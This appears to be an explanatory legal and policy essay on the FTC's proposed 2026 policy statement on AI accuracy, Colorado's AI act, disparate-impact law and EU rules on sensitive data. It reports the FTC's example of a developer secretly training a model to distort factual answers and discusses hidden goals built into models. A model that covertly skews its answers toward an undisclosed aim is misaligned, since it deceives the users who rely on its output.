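The FTC (2026) announced its proposed policy statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of the month. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted a final version. A policy statement creates no new legal duties, but companies can learn from it which cases the agency might bring and how it interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

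Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the usual test. A company deceives if it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects their choices. The FTC applies the test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that current technology and resources allow.
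2. Consumers rely on that promise. The FTC cites a figure that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal gives users a worse answer than they had reason to expect.
4. If the company doesn't tell them, it misleads them about something important, whatever its motive.

The proposal's best-known example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists political or public pressure and fear of liability under state law as other possible motives.

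The FTC makes several exceptions. Hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a chatbot's technical limitations, are not deceptive in themselves, but misleading people about how often they occur can be. A company may refuse to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect and may impose limits for cybersecurity. The FTC accepts that systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes want fiction, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

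BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that the proposal emphasises disclosure and doesn't ban steering outright. A company can therefore also avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. According to the summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is putting other goals ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

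Suppose a software firm sells the lender in the loan example a model advertised as the most accurate available predictor of repayment, without disclosing that it has added a fairness penalty. On the FTC's theory this is probably deceptive, because the lender asked for the most accurate prediction and got one adjusted for fairness. The firm can sell the same model without deceiving anyone if it states prominently that it has adjusted the scores to narrow a gap between groups.

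The hospital score that predicted cost is a harder case. Retraining it to predict illness would have made it worse at predicting cost but better at finding the patients the hospital wanted to help. Since the FTC measures a system against the user's objective, its theory should allow that change. The same theory might be used against a company that sold a prediction of cost as a measure of medical need.

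### Where the proposal came from

The proposal follows two executive orders by President Trump. In July 2025 he signed Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits the language models that federal agencies may buy. He cited an AI model's inaccurate pictures of historical figures, a clear reference to Gemini. The order requires models to put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Their developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should apply these principles when they buy AI.

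Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order also lets a vendor meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The three groups accept that a government may generally choose what kind of speech it pays for, but they object to the FTC applying the same preferences to products that companies sell to everyone else.

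The proposal followed directly from Order 14365, which Trump issued in December 2025. He told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", and said Colorado's law might force models to give false results. He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What have the companies promised?

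The FTC's case depends on a promise that most AI companies have never explicitly made. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, vague boasting that the law assumes nobody takes literally. When an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC normally needs evidence, such as a consumer survey, that people understood it that way. The proposal instead derives one promise for the whole industry from several companies' advertisements.

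Sayyed adds that the 90% figure shows only that people rely on chatbots. Those people might still expect chatbots to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. Public Knowledge and its partners point out that the advertisements also make different promises. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

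The FTC could bring a case over an explicit claim of accuracy without a new policy, and such a claim is easier to enforce than a slogan. It could also commission the missing surveys. Sayyed suggests that the agency use its power to demand information from companies to find out what they promise and whether the suspected steering happens. According to Sayyed, the proposal's main evidence of secret distortion is a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

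### Is there an unaltered model to compare with?

Another objection is that nobody can say what a chatbot would produce if its developer left it alone. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that a language model has no natural state in which it tells the truth. After its initial training, it imitates its sources, including their contradictions and mistakes. Developers make it more reliable through further training and instructions, so its accuracy results from steering.

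But the FTC doesn't need a model free of human choices to make its case. It can compare the product with the company's own claims, or compare two versions that differ only in the hidden goal, much as Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with and without a diversity instruction. The comparison is even simpler for a credit model, because the developer can retrain it on the same records without the fairness penalty.

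No neutral chatbot exists to serve as a standard, so the objection is strong against a general duty to make chatbots neutral. It is much weaker against a case about one secret instruction whose effect investigators can measure, though they would also have to show that the company meant to pursue the hidden goal. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring recommendations, for instance, may be an unintended result of training.

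### When there is no best answer

ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All of them put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King. ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, so an investigator could not say which company had suppressed the best answer.

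The firm also describes cases in which the user's objective is unclear. People like chatbots that agree with them, so a developer who trains a chatbot to disagree with mistaken users may be overriding what those users want or giving them the accuracy they expect. A chatbot that guesses whenever it is unsure answers more questions but makes more mistakes. Every developer has to decide how sure the model must be before it answers, and the FTC's exception for hallucinations doesn't settle whether that decision counts as steering.

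This matters less for the FTC's main example, which concerns a factual question. Sayyed accepts that accuracy is a meaningful standard there, but not for advice about a marriage or a draft of a persuasive essay. He would limit the policy to claims that somebody can check, such as a claim that a system consulted the sources it named or did not use data it was supposed to leave out. The policy would still cover a credit model with a secret penalty, but not most complaints that a chatbot's opinions lean one way.

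### Does correcting bias make a model less accurate?

Several commenters accuse the FTC of assuming that fairness and accuracy conflict. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) says that civil rights laws can make AI more accurate because they require companies to look for errors that affect particular groups. It gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men than women for jobs because men searched for work more aggressively, a difference unrelated to their qualifications. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition systems that were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked better for white men than for other people. Better training data and other corrections improved them.

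The second example is a weaker answer to the FTC than it looks. Adding photographs of under-represented people gives a model more information, which usually helps it. A fairness penalty adds no information and can make a model less accurate, particularly when the records are correct and the groups really differ. But an override can also raise true accuracy, as the results on biased labels and health costs showed. A rule that treated corrections of bias as always suppressing accuracy, or as always an improvement, would be wrong.

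The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that the FTC condemns as ideological "any attempts" to address bias. The passages that other commenters quote don't go that far. In them, the FTC writes of a company that might "suppress accuracy" in favour of "so-called 'equity'", which leaves room for corrections that don't suppress accuracy. But the FTC doesn't explain how to tell which corrections do, so a cautious company might stop correcting bias altogether.

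A company that claims to have removed bias also needs evidence. In an earlier case, the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias without adequate support.

### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts what the US government may do about private speech, including speech it thinks is slanted. Public Knowledge and its partners say that if the FTC applied its argument to newspapers, it could require any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its coverage or print a prominent warning, because newspapers promise to report the truth and readers rely on them. They argue that courts would reject such a policy, and that a future administration could use the same power over chatbots to police answers about vaccines or climate science.

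They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. The Court added that the government may not try to correct the balance of private opinion. The proposal's examples all point in one political direction, as Sayyed also observes. It names equity and "left-wing ideology" as hidden goals, yet exempts some safety refusals, which can frustrate a user's request just as much.

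Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements. On this view, the agency is regulating the company's advertising rather than the chatbot's output, since the company can keep its model unchanged if it describes the model honestly. *Moody* doesn't settle the matter, because the Court did not decide whether training an AI model is protected expression.

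The strength of the reply depends on what the company must disclose. The government can generally require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. It has much less power to make them take a position on a disputed question, and requiring the notice "this model puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would do that. Public Knowledge and its partners suggest that a requirement to publish system prompts might survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and nobody has to characterise it. They cite a survey in which 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about these prompts. But publishing a system prompt wouldn't reveal a goal the developer had built in through training.

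The ACLU distinguishes chatbots from models that make decisions. A chatbot's answers can be expression, but refusing somebody a job or a flat is conduct, which the government has long been able to regulate. The free-speech objection therefore gives little help to a company that hides an adjustment in its credit or hiring model, or to one that wants to escape a state's discrimination law.

### Can the FTC override state law?

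The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and that the federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. Even critics of the proposal accept that a company can't defend a deceptive practice by saying a state required it.

They dispute that any state does. A company could adjust its model to satisfy Colorado's law and tell its users so, which the FTC itself says would prevent the deception. Sayyed therefore sees no conflict between the two laws. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by breaking state AI laws than by following them. The ACLU adds that consumers may well expect a hiring or lending tool to comply with discrimination law.

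Federal law can also displace a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that Colorado's law does this by pushing developers into changes too complicated to disclose properly, but that would be difficult to prove without evidence from real products.

Courts decide whether federal law overrides state law, and they give little weight to an agency's opinion in a non-binding document. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they also interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Sayyed says that if the FTC wants a binding rule for the whole industry, it must use the slower procedure Congress set, with hearings and a body of evidence. Until then, it can announce its theory and test it by suing a company.

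Some commenters share the FTC's aims but doubt its method. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute agrees that a patchwork of state rules burdens companies, which can't easily build fifty versions of a model, but it wants Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to stay out of judging outputs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies supports the proposal and, in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), asks the FTC to extend it by making companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments.

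There is more agreement on the basic law. Sayyed accepts that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, that good motives don't excuse deception and that fine print can't correct a misleading advertisement. He also wants to keep the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error. Public Knowledge and its partners want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, but they support the agency's earlier cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as one that sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer.

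### The dispute over Colorado

Colorado passed the law at the centre of this argument in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by the "high-risk" AI systems they developed or used, such as those that help decide on jobs, loans and housing. The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, but excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Legislators later postponed the law's start to June 2026.

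In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side but based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said companies could avoid unequal impacts only by paying attention to people's race and sex, so the state was pressing them to discriminate. It also objected that the exception for diversity allowed discrimination in favour of some groups.

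The argument is strongest against methods that treat individuals differently, such as setting a lower cut-off for one group. It is weaker against correcting faulty labels or choosing the less unequal of two equally accurate models, because everyone then faces the same rule.

Colorado replaced the law before a court settled the question. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 replaced it on 14 May 2026, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new act as shifting attention from the technology to its effects on people. The act gives people a right to meaningful human review of some automated decisions.

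*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the rules the FTC criticised most had already been replaced by the time it published its proposal. The FTC also objects to the replacement, saying that AI companies could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products, and might change the outputs to protect themselves.

Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules for the new act on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the duties to begin at least a year after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) replies for the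 Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise isn't binding and the phrase is undefined.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. Even if the new act survives, a company that changes a model to comply with it may still face questions from the FTC about what it told its customers.

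### When avoiding one kind of discrimination risks another

The Justice Department's argument draws on an old conflict in US law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for some jobs without showing that they mattered for the work, and these requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

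Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into employment law in 1991. Someone who challenges a hiring practice must first show that it causes a gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with a smaller gap.

An employer with a hiring model therefore has a reason to measure the model's effect on each group and compare it with other models, which requires data on race and sex. But the same 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs according to race or sex. If a hiring model's score counts as a test score, the law rules out the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues favour. Lipton and colleagues showed that such cut-offs are at least as accurate as any blind rule that equalises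 hiring rates, so the law may lead employers to use a less accurate method.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered what an employer may do after it finds a racial gap in test results. New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed, and that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have broken the law. It also said that employers may consider fairness to all groups when they design a test, before anyone takes it.

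By analogy, a developer who compares several models and picks a fairer one before using it probably faces less legal risk than an employer who changes the results of people who have already applied. Training with a fairness penalty falls in between. The finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input, but the developer used group data to train it, and it may have learned to use proxies for group membership. Courts have given little guidance on that case.

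Lenders face a similar problem. The most accurate way to equalise approval rates is to set a separate cut-off for each group, but US credit law generally forbids setting different cut-offs by race.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give such cases low priority and makes it federal policy to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. That December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact.

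But an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress. The 1991 employment provisions remain in force, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. Private individuals can still sue. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case brought by a man who had applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed. A company that stops checking its model for gaps because federal agencies have lost interest could still lose in court.

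### The European approach to sensitive data

The European Union's data protection law forbids companies to process information about a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on that list. Without data on ethnicity, a developer can't easily find out whether a model works worse for one ethnic group, or train it with a penalty on that gap in performance.

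The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process these kinds of sensitive data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

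In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that kept the requirement of strict necessity.

The exception allows a developer to learn which group people belong to, but it doesn't authorise treating those groups differently. A European lender could use ethnic data to discover that its model is less accurate for one group, then correct the labels or collect better inputs. If it lent to some applicants and refused others with the same score because of their ethnicity, that would still have to satisfy European discrimination law.
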